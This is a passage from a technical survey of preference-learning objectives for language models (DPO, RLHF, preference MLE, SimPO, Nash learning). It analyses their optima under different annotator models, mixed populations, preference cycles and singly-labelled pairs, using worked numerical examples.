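This is the RLHF solution for the reward log p*. Dumoulin and colleagues describe it as a product of experts, in which a response is probable only if both distributions give it enough probability. They trained a one-dimensional model with DPO at β = 1, 4 and 16, and the results matched the formula. Setting β above one flattens p*. Language-model developers usually set β far below one, which sharpens it.

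A developer can also use the same algebra to choose an equation that gives a desired optimum. For example, when annotators follow the Luce rule, f = 1/α and g = (1 − 1/α) log π_ref give π_θ ∝ π_ref^(1−α) · p*^α. This weighted geometric mean moves from the reference model to p* as α goes from zero to one. Varying β in DPO does not guarantee such a path.

### Preference maximum likelihood

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) bases its methods on one assumption of this kind. It treats p* as the language model that training should recover, and sets

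P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = p*(y₁ | x)^γ / [p*(y₁ | x)^γ + p*(y₂ | x)^γ].

This is a preference behavior distribution equation with f = γ and g = 0. At γ = 1 it is the Luce rule, and smaller values move every choice probability closer to 50%. For language models, γ must be small because the probabilities of two ordinary responses can differ enormously. If their log-probabilities are −60 and −100, the Luce rule gives odds of about 10¹⁷ to one in favor of the more probable response. With γ = 0.01, the scaled log-probabilities differ by only 0.4, and the annotator prefers the more probable response 60% of the time.

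To derive a loss, one divides the numerator and denominator by p*(y₁ | x)^γ, which gives σ(γ log p*(y₁ | x) − γ log p*(y₂ | x)). Putting the trainable policy in place of p* and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice gives the preference MLE loss (MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimation), the average over the dataset of

−log σ(γ log π_θ(y_w | x) − γ log π_θ(y_l | x)).

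In practice *Beyond RLHF* adds a penalty, β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), to keep the policy near its starting point. With the prompt omitted, the terms line up with DPO's as follows:

| | Preference MLE | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's term inside σ | γ log[π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l)] | β log[π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l)] |
| Reference model's term inside σ | none | −β log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] |
| Penalty outside σ | β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | none |

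The first row differs only in the name of the constant. In DPO, β controls both the noise in the annotator's choices and how closely the trained model stays to the reference model. Preference MLE uses a separate constant for each.

In DPO, the reference model's term is a fixed number for each pair, and it cancels the reference model's own ranking of the two responses. Preference MLE has no such term, so training starts from that ranking and has to reverse it wherever the labels disagree. A good fit to the preference MLE loss therefore gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which a good fit to the DPO loss need not do.

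The penalty outside σ covers responses that no annotator has compared. It is an average over the policy's own output, so it grows if the policy moves probability onto text that the reference model would rarely generate. Estimating this average requires sampling from the policy during training. On four GPUs, preference MLE took about six hours for a summarisation task that took DPO three.

The penalty was weak in those runs, with β = 0.00001 and γ = 0.01. At the start of training, widening a pair's log-probability gap by one unit lowers its loss by about 0.005, while one unit of KL divergence adds 0.00001. Preference MLE still ended closer to the reference model than DPO did. The penalty may not be the reason, because preference MLE also trained at a third of DPO's learning rate, with batches eight times as large and therefore far fewer updates.

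A penalty of any fixed strength β > 0 also keeps the optimum away from p*, no matter how many labels there are, so the paper's proof that preference MLE converges to p* sets β to zero.

No amount of preference data can determine the exponent γ. If the labels follow a Bradley-Terry reward r, the formula p* ∝ exp(r/γ) reproduces every choice probability exactly, whatever γ is. *Beyond RLHF* treats γ as a setting to tune, using 0.01 for preference MLE and 0.1 for its distillation method on the same summarisation task. If γ described the annotators, it would not depend on the training method. The choice of γ greatly changes p*. When annotators prefer one response to another by three to one, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under p* is 3¹⁰ with γ = 0.1 and 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, with γ = 0.01.

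The paper defends its assumption by noting that most earlier research also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. That defence applies only to the form of the choice probabilities, which one can test against labels. The claim that the policy should reproduce the distribution p* needs a different argument, because the labels are equally compatible with other targets.

### Three responses and one set of labels

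A small example with invented figures shows how much the target can vary. Suppose that annotators follow the Luce rule with p* = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for responses A, B and C. They prefer C to A 71% of the time, C to B 62.5% and B to A 60%. The reference model has nearly the opposite ranking, with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With unlimited labels, preference MLE without its penalty ends at probabilities proportional to p*^(1/γ), and DPO ends at probabilities proportional to π_ref · p*^(1/β):

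| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' p* | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Preference MLE, γ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Preference MLE, γ = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

For DPO at β = 1, multiplying the two distributions gives 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05. Dividing these by their sum, 0.26, gives the figures in the table. C's probability has nearly doubled, but the policy still produces A most often, although annotators like A least. Preference MLE at γ = 1 recovers p* and produces C half the time.

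At β = 0.1, DPO raises p* to the tenth power before multiplying by the reference probabilities. This increases the ratio of C to A from 2.5 to about 9,500, which far outweighs the six-to-one ratio in favor of A under the reference model. C ends with 98% of the probability, almost twice its share under p*. As β falls, the most probable response changes twice. It is A when β is above about 0.59, B between 0.59 and 0.47, and C below that. No value of β gives p* itself, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

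All five trained policies fit the labels perfectly, so more labels would not help to choose between them. At β = 1, for instance, DPO's implicit rewards are −0.26 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.65 for C. The gap between C and A is 0.92, and σ(0.92) is 0.71, which matches the share of annotators who prefer C to A.

The choice between them depends on what the developer wants. If p* describes how often each response should appear, DPO does not reproduce it at any β. If log p* is a reward to weigh against staying close to a trusted reference model, then (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) is the exact optimum at β = 1, and reproducing p* would give the reference model no weight.

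### Length

Real responses also differ in length, which is a problem for the plain Luce rule. A language model's probability for a response is a product with one factor per token, so it shrinks as the response grows. If each token has a probability of 0.25, a 20-token response has a probability of about 10⁻¹² and a 40-token response about 10⁻²⁴. An annotator who followed the Luce rule with these probabilities as p* would choose the shorter response almost every time.

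The bias persists even when p* almost never produces short text. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as the p* of a simulated annotator. Under the plain Luce rule, this annotator preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time. The arithmetic above suggests why. If such a model gives a sentence a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at 20 tokens, the 20-token response becomes a million times less probable than before, but it is still about a million times more probable than the 40-token one. The model rarely produces short sentences because there are so many more long ones, even though each long one has a minute probability.

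Human annotators tend, if anything, to slightly prefer longer responses, according to research that Dumoulin and colleagues cite. A Luce rule can still fit their labels, but only with an odd p*. If annotators like a long response as much as a short one, p* must give the two equal probability. There are vastly more possible long responses than short ones, so if many of them are about as good, p* must put nearly all its probability on long text.

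*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes the corresponding effect in training. When the preferred response is longer, a loss based on summed log-probabilities pushes the model to inflate the probability of long sequences. In the paper's experiments, this produced longer text of lower quality.

Both papers correct for length by dividing a response's log-probability by its number of tokens, L(y). Dumoulin and colleagues write this as a choice model:

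P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = p*(y₁)^(1/L(y₁)) / [p*(y₁)^(1/L(y₁)) + p*(y₂)^(1/L(y₂))].

Here p*(y)^(1/L(y)) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the annotator compares how probable the responses are per token. Under this rule, the annotator trained on long sentences preferred short ones to long ones only 5% of the time. An annotator trained on sentences of all lengths up to 50 tokens preferred short ones 36% of the time, down from 99%. The rule is another preference behavior distribution equation, with f(y) = 1/L(y) and g = 0, so Theorem 2 applies. If annotators choose this way, a policy trained with the same rule recovers p*.

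SimPO (simple preference optimization) uses this choice model with a scaling constant β. Its loss is the average of

−log σ((β/L(y_w)) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/L(y_l)) log π_θ(y_l | x) − m),

where m is a margin that Meng and colleagues call γ. It uses no reference model and no KL penalty. They found that β between 2 and 2.5 and m between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well. With β = 2 and no margin, a response whose tokens have an average probability of 0.30 beats one whose average is 0.25 about 59% of the time, whatever their lengths.

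SimPO subtracts the margin from the score of whichever response won, so its loss is not an exact likelihood. Meng and colleagues compare the margin to the home advantage in sports versions of the Bradley-Terry model, but home advantage belongs to a team known before the match. With a margin of m = 1 and equal scores, each response wins with a modelled probability of 0.27, and the two probabilities add up to only 0.54. One could assign the rest to ties, but the data contain none. The margin also widens the fitted score gaps. For a pair on which 75% of annotators agree, a margin of m = 1 raises the best-fitting gap from 1.10 to 1.78.

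DPO partly protects against the length effect by subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. Long responses have low probability under both models, so the subtraction cancels much of the effect. R-DPO, a variant that Meng and colleagues include in their comparison, assumes that annotators reward length for its own sake, and adds a bonus for each token to the score inside σ. The bonus accounts for that part of their choices, so the policy does not have to become wordier to fit them.

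The experiments offer qualified support for length normalisation. Meng and colleagues compared several methods on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. After a statistical correction for length, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model won 21.5% of comparisons when trained with SimPO and 15.1% with DPO. CPO (contrastive preference optimization), whose main term is the unnormalised preference MLE loss, reached 9.8%. It adds supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response instead of a KL penalty. RRHF, which normalises for length but uses a ranking loss like SLiC-HF's, reached 11.6%, so normalisation alone does not explain SimPO's lead.

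A method does not always need it either, since *Beyond RLHF* later reported a better result for preference MLE than for DPO on the same benchmark. A small γ may help. At γ = 0.01, the preference for the 20-token response over the 40-token one falls from near certainty to about 57%.

### Regret

All these choice models score what the annotator is shown. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also judge how good the decisions behind it were. They study annotators who compare short segments of behaviour from agents that act over many steps. Researchers usually assume that a segment's score is its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues instead propose *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available.

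To define regret, let V*(s) be the total future reward that the best policy can expect from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the total if the agent takes action a first and follows the best policy afterwards. The difference A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the *optimal advantage*. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of −A* over its steps, and the choice probability is

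P(segment 1 ≻ segment 2) = σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1).

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step segment it walks towards the goal, and in another it walks away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Walking away wastes the current step and adds another to the journey, so its regret is 2 per step and 4 in total. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of annotators will prefer the segment that approaches the goal. Partial return can also favour a lucky gamble, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, over a sensible decision.

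Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid-world task. The regret model predicted these preferences better than partial return did, and it led to policies that better matched what people wanted. The model assumes that annotators can recognise the best behaviour, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where people lack expertise. Behaviour in a grid world is easy to judge, so the result may not carry over to long technical answers.

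The two models agree on ordinary preference pairs. Knox and colleagues show that they agree when both segments start in the same state, actions have deterministic effects and both segments run to the end of the task. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions, because they start from the same text, each token is appended to the text before it, and both responses are finished. Regret subtracts the response's reward from V*(x), and V*(x) cancels when the two regrets are compared because it is the same for both responses. In the KL-penalised problem V*(x) equals β log Z(x), so DPO's implicit reward, r − β log Z(x), is an optimal advantage.

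Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turn the regret model into a direct training method. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. With γ as the size of the bonus, the optimal advantage is then γ log π*(a | s), where π* is the optimal policy for that problem. Substituting this into the regret model gives a choice probability that depends only on the policy:

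P(segment 1 ≻ segment 2) = σ(γ Σ₁ log π*(a | s) − γ Σ₂ log π*(a | s)),

where each sum runs over the steps of one segment. (The original also discounts later steps.) Hejna and colleagues fit a trainable policy to this formula by maximum likelihood and prove that, with unlimited preferences from annotators who follow the regret model, it recovers π*.

If the actions are tokens and the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the log-probabilities sum to the log-probability of the whole response, and the loss is the preference MLE loss. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty changes the advantage to β log[π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] and gives the DPO loss. The losses are the same, but the target in *Beyond RLHF* is a distribution that directly governs the annotators' choices, while here it is the policy that maximizes the annotators' reward plus the entropy bonus.

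Hejna and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot manipulation. It matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times as fast. With denser preference data, it did better than they did on five of six tasks. These results could be due to easier optimisation as well as a better model of annotators. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), a paper on learning safe behaviour from fixed data, builds on the method for both reasons.

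The choice between reward and regret matters more in conversations with several turns. A clarifying question may earn little reward itself but still be the best response, because it leads to a better answer later. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that developers who train chat models usually optimise each turn separately, as if later turns did not matter. This shortcut is questionable if the reward model has learned reward. But if annotators judge regret, the reward model has learned the optimal advantage, which already includes the effect on later turns. Picking the best-scoring response at each turn is then correct.

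*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that one can derive the standard method for language models from either assumption. It adds that partial return remains attractive because it makes a reward function simpler to learn.

The table below lists each method's optimum, assuming unlimited labels, pairs that cover all responses, and a policy that can represent any distribution. L is the number of tokens in the response.

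| Method | Score that sets the choice | Optimum if annotators choose by that score | Optimum if annotators follow the plain Luce rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | r(y) | r(y) plus a constant | log p*(y) plus a constant |
| Preference MLE without KL penalty | γ log p*(y) | p* | proportional to p*^(1/γ) |
| DPO | β log[p*(y)/π_ref(y)] | p* | proportional to π_ref · p*^(1/β) |
| SimPO without margin | (β/L) log p*(y) | p* | π_θ^(1/L) proportional to p*^(1/β) |
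| Contrastive preference learning, one response per prompt | negated regret, γ log π*(y) | π*, the best policy for the annotators' reward plus an entropy bonus | proportional to p*^(1/γ) |

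## When preferences come from many people or fit no single ranking

All of these results assume that every label reflects the same set of scores. Preference datasets usually pool labels from many people, and the loss does not depend on who gave each label. Dumoulin and colleagues call the resulting error *annotator misspecification*: the training loss assumes one way of choosing, and the annotators follow another. RLHF is as prone to this error as DPO, because developers fit its Bradley-Terry reward model to the same labels with the same formula.

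### Two annotators and one model

Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. In each trial, one of them, picked at random, compares two cups at random temperatures. The record contains the temperatures and the choice but not the annotator's name. The simulation reused the two peaks from the earlier one-dimensional experiment and gave one to each annotator. The annotator with the narrow peak supplied 40% of the labels. A policy trained under the Luce rule missed the temperatures that either annotator liked best and favoured the lukewarm ones in between, which neither enjoys.

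In the earlier experiment, a single annotator who liked both peaks caused no such trouble. Invented figures for three temperatures show the difference:

| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator's p* | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Second annotator's p* | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Luce-rule fit to their pooled choices | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

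A single person whose p* was the average in the third row would choose iced coffee over lukewarm 68% of the time. The two annotators choose it 81% and 5% of the time, which averages to 43%. In the averaged distribution, the second annotator's 0.01 for iced coffee hardly matters next to the first annotator's 0.80, but in a vote, the second annotator's near-certain choice of lukewarm counts as much as the first annotator's choice. The fitted policy therefore serves lukewarm coffee 40% of the time, although each annotator would want it only 19% of the time.

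The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues trained one language model on sentences of 1 to 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50, and used them as simulated annotators. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths up to 50 tokens, generated 32,768 pairs and then served as the policy to be tuned. In one dataset, one of the two annotators, chosen at random, labelled each pair. In the other, a single annotator whose p* was the average of the two models labelled every pair. After training on the first dataset, the policy wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator model did. After training on the second, it wrote mostly short and long ones, as it should. The annotators and the policy all used the length-normalised rule, so the plain Luce rule's bias towards short text can't explain the result.

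### Recovering the separate groups

One remedy is to fit a model that assumes several annotators. In the coffee simulation, Dumoulin and colleagues trained two copies of the policy together, with a little noise to make them differ, and predicted each choice with a weighted average of the two copies' choice probabilities. This recovered both annotators' tastes without any record of who had chosen what. The approach failed in the sentence-length experiment, and it requires the developer to know the number of groups in advance.

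Pairwise labels may not contain enough information to separate the groups. In the table above, one person with the p* in the last row would produce the same labels as the two annotators, so no test of fit could tell the two cases apart, however many labels it used. The coffee simulation probably avoided this problem because it covered a continuous range of temperatures and allowed exactly two annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot, in general, identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that an even split may come from two groups with opposite preferences or from people who saw no difference but had to pick one response.

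*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no standard estimator can learn from anonymous labels how much reward gaps vary between people. Pairs of labels known to come from the same person are enough, and the paper uses them to correct DPO approximately. Annotator identities would help more, as would details such as age or location if they predict people's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO that alternate between inferring each annotator's type and training a policy for each type. The developer must then decide which policy each user gets.

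### Cycles

Pooling labels can also produce preferences that no Bradley-Terry model fits. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses an equivalent population to show that pooled preferences can be circular even if every individual is consistent.

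Suppose two-thirds of comparisons favor A over B, two-thirds favor B over C, and two-thirds favor C over A. To match these majorities, Bradley-Terry scores would have to differ by ln 2, or about 0.69, in each pair. No set of scores can do this, because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 2.08. If every pair is equally common, the maximum-likelihood fit gives all three responses the same score, because at the maximum each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and here each response wins half of its comparisons. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, with an average loss of 0.693, whereas a model that predicted the true majorities would have an average loss of 0.637.

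When the three responses have equal scores, DPO and RLHF both leave the policy at the reference model, no matter how many labels are used. Preference MLE without its penalty makes the three responses equally likely.

The outcome changes if one pair is rare. If almost nobody compares A with C, the fit follows the other two pairs and scores A 1.39 above C. It therefore predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although C actually wins two times out of three. If the rare pair is A and B, B ranks first. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit depends on how often each pair is compared, whatever process produced the labels. Each pair counts in proportion to its frequency, as in Gopalan and colleagues' formula for DPO.

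### Nash learning

One way to handle cycles is to replace scores with a *general preference model*, which takes both responses as input and estimates the probability that the first one wins. It can therefore represent the cycle exactly. If a pair is rare, the model's estimate for that pair is less precise, but its other estimates are not distorted, at least if the network is flexible enough. Scoring 10 candidate responses takes 10 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 45. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes this quadratic growth in computation as prohibitive in earlier pairwise models.

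Without scores, there is no reward to maximise. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace it with a game in which two policies each write a response and the preference model determines their chances of winning. They look for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

This is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each and ties with every opponent. A policy that always wrote A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always wrote C.

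To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues have the current policy write one response and a blend of the current policy and the reference model write another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the first response wins, with a KL penalty as in RLHF. They prove that an idealised version converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. On Reddit summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge, the best setting beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons. With a blend weighted heavily towards the reference model, the win rate fell to 28%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment does not show that either approach is better, since the two relied on different learned models and the settings were not closely tuned.

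They also argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better. In their example, three types of people produce a cycle much like the one above. If the types make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, reward maximisation always picks the same response, and a slight change in the shares makes it switch entirely to another. The equilibrium stays close to equal probabilities. But this contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. The Bradley-Terry scores here differ by at most about 0.02, so with β = 0.1, RLHF would change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most 1.2.

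*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which proposes a different game, notes that the Nash equilibrium must randomise between responses whenever none is majority-preferred. This is a drawback because each user in the cycle above would get A, B or C by chance, regardless of which they prefer. Nash learning also does not solve the coffee problem. With the invented figures for three temperatures, lukewarm beats iced and hot 57% of the time each, so the equilibrium without a KL penalty always serves lukewarm.

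### Distortion

Even without cycles, the Bradley-Terry ranking for a mixed population may not match how satisfied people are on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) recounts a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues about preferences that depend on information the model lacks, such as the annotator's identity. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores rank responses by their average probability of winning, which voting theorists call the *Borda count*.

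In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this can reduce users' satisfaction. Each user in their model has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(s[u(y₁) − u(y₂)]). The constant s (β in the paper) sets how reliably users pick the response they like better. A method's *distortion* is based on the ratio between the highest average utility any policy could reach within a given KL divergence of the reference model and the average utility of the policy the method produces. The distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations, reference models and KL limits, with unlimited labels. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

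For large s, the bounds are roughly as follows:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between s and s²/4 | can grow exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
| Any method, one label per user | at least s/2 | at least s/2 |

DPO shares a row with RLHF because the two are equivalent in this setting. IPO also belongs in that row when there is no KL limit. If users prefer their favourite response to their least favourite 99% of the time, s is about 4.6. Nash learning then has an exact bound of 2.34, so it always achieves at least 43% of the possible average utility. For RLHF and DPO without a KL limit, the guarantee is that figure squared, about 18%.

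No method can avoid the loss entirely, because the logistic function flattens out and votes understate strong preferences. Suppose that 19% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from any other, while 81% get 0.1 from every other response and 0 from A. With s = 4.6, the votes split evenly between any two responses, because the small group almost always votes for A while the large group votes against it only 61% of the time. With many responses and one label per user, no method can identify A, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of each other response is 0.08.

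The exponential bound for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the training pairs and the reference model. In that example, nearly every comparison involves a popular response C, so the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. B beats C slightly more often than A does because a tiny minority loves B, although A has a far higher average utility. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit rules out C, and RLHF selects B over A because B has the higher score. If developers sample the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, the loss has no upper limit.

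These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion gets with a KL limit when the pairs come from the reference model itself, which is common. They also analyze one prompt at a time, allow the policy to be any distribution over responses, and assume that every user follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same s. They treat utilities as comparable between people and take the average as the goal. A developer who cares more about the worst-served users would need a different measure.

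### How well the model fits real preferences

Recent measurements mostly concern AI judges, whose labels now often replace human ones. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) looked for cycles in judgments of long answers and found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Choices in the Bradley-Terry model are random and sometimes form cycles too, so these rates don't refute it. If comparisons were independent, three equally good responses would form a cycle 25% of the time, and three responses with successive scores 1.1 apart would form one 11% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a mixture of several orderings predicts language models' choices better than one does, which is more direct evidence against a single ranking.

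The evidence on cycles in people's preferences is older and less settled. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* cites two papers for cycles in human preference data, while Munos and colleagues describe whether individuals have circular preferences as a long-standing question. Even preferences without cycles can violate the model. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the model multiplies the odds, so exactly 90% must prefer A to C. If only 80% do, there is no cycle, but the preferences still don't fit the model.

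The way developers build datasets can also hide a poor fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model always fits if, for each prompt, the winners and losers come independently from two sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the winners' source and its probability under the losers' source, whatever people would have preferred. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often circular and uses the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles in conflict with a reward model aligned to human-verified data. This may well remove errors, but it also removes some of the evidence that the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly.

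### Whether the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend reward models on different grounds. A reward model that ranks responses correctly can pick the best one even if its choice probabilities are wrong, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work. They show that Bradley-Terry training aims for a correct ranking, and so does training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs on six base models and found the classifiers a workable alternative.

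This defence holds when a developer generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. It requires a correct order to exist, and none does when preferences form a cycle. In a divided population, the fit may recover the Borda order, which can rank a response with low average utility first.

It is also weaker for RLHF and DPO, whose policies depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. If three responses are equally likely under the reference model and β = 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 lead to a policy that produces the best response 67% of the time. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 put the responses in the same order, but the policy produces the best one 94% of the time.

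## What maximum likelihood does when each pair is labelled once

Maximum likelihood estimates the size of a reward gap from how often annotators disagree about a pair, and a pair with one label contains no disagreement. When 15 of 20 annotators chose the first response, the best-fitting gap was 1.1. If only one annotator labels the pair and picks the first response, the Bradley-Terry probability of that label is σ(gap), which is 0.75 at a gap of 1.1, 0.95 at 3 and 0.99995 at 10. A larger gap always fits better, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

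Collecting more labels for a pair helps only if the annotators disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time, and five will be unanimous 33% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use the same 80% preference to show how unanimous labels affect the policy. When the few labels collected all agree, the estimated preference probability is 1, which requires an infinite reward gap. The RLHF formula then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

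### Why the gap keeps growing

Let m be the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for the preferred response, minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βm), and gradient descent pushes m upwards with a force of βσ(−βm). At β = 0.1 the figures are:

| Gap m | Modelled probability of the label | Loss | Upward push, 0.1σ(−0.1m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
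| 10 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.0000045 |

The gradient shrinks quickly as m grows but never reaches zero. It would be zero only if the modelled probability, σ(βm), equalled the observed share of wins. With a single label that share is 1, and σ(βm) is always below 1.

A larger β slows the growth of m, but m still grows without limit. If gradient descent acts on m directly with a step size of one, m takes about 270 steps to reach 10 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 steps at β = 1, because at β = 1 the loss is almost flat long before m reaches 10.

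The reward model in RLHF is trained with the same loss and, in principle, has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. If the reward model gives a gap of 3, the best policy at β = 0.1 has m = 3/0.1 = 30. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this limit on m.

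### Optimal policies that rarely produce the preferred response

Fisch and colleagues describe where the DPO loss leads under two assumptions: no response appears in more than one pair, and every response has its own free parameter. Their Proposition 1 states that at every global minimum, the ratio

π_θ(y_w) π_ref(y_l) / [π_θ(y_l) π_ref(y_w)]

is infinite for every training pair, for any β > 0. Corollary 1 adds the condition that the reference model gives each response a probability strictly between zero and one. A policy is then optimal exactly when it puts all its probability on responses that never appear as rejected, and gives every preferred response a probability above zero. (Strictly, these are limits, because a softmax policy never reaches zero.)

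To be optimal, a policy only has to give the preferred response a probability above zero and the rejected response a probability of zero. Suppose a prompt has a preferred response, a rejected response and a third that nobody has compared. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0 and 0.01, in that order, is optimal, and so is one that gives them 0.01, 0 and 0.99.

The loss can be lower for the worse policy even before the limit. Suppose that both responses in a pair start with probability 0.10, with β = 0.1 and a loss of 0.693. If training moves the preferred response to 0.19 and the rejected one to 0.01, the loss falls to 0.557. If it moves them to 0.01 and 0.0001, the loss falls to 0.489, although the preferred response is now a tenth as likely as at the start. *Rethinking DPO* points out that driving the rejected response towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens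 to the preferred one. A preferred response that starts at 0.10 can add at most 2.3 to the log-ratio gap by rising to certainty, whereas a rejected response can add any amount by falling.

Pairs that share responses don't necessarily prevent this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated three actions and labelled each of the three pairs once, so that the labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all its probability on the top action at every β they tried. With one free score per response, the fit is finite only if every response beats every other, directly or through a chain of wins. The three labels in the simulation would have met this condition only if they had formed a cycle.

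### Shared parameters

Language models have no free parameter for each response, since the same weights compute the probability of every text. Fisch and colleagues concede that their setting is simplistic, but argue that real policies have billions of parameters and usually one or a few labels per pair. This is a good answer for the gap, because a network that can fit every label can also keep widening every gap.

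The theorem doesn't explain why preferred responses become rarer, because in its model gradient descent makes them more common. With a single pair, each step raises the preferred response's parameter, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and changes no others, so the preferred response's probability rises towards one. The theorem describes all the optimal policies, including many that training would never reach from the reference model. When responses share parameters, however, training can reach the bad ones.

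Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words policy, which has one weight per word and ignores word order. Let the vocabulary be "very", "good", "bad" and "film", all equally likely at first, and let an annotator prefer "very good film" to "very bad film". Only "good" and "bad" differ between the two, so training raises the weight of "good", lowers that of "bad" by the same amount, and leaves the others at zero:

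| Weight of "good" | "very good film" | "very bad film" | "good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.004% | almost 0 | 96% |

The probability of the preferred response rises at first and then collapses, while the policy learns to repeat the word that distinguished it from the rejected response. Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which probability moves to sequences made up of the token whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected one. The collapse is faster when the two responses are similar.

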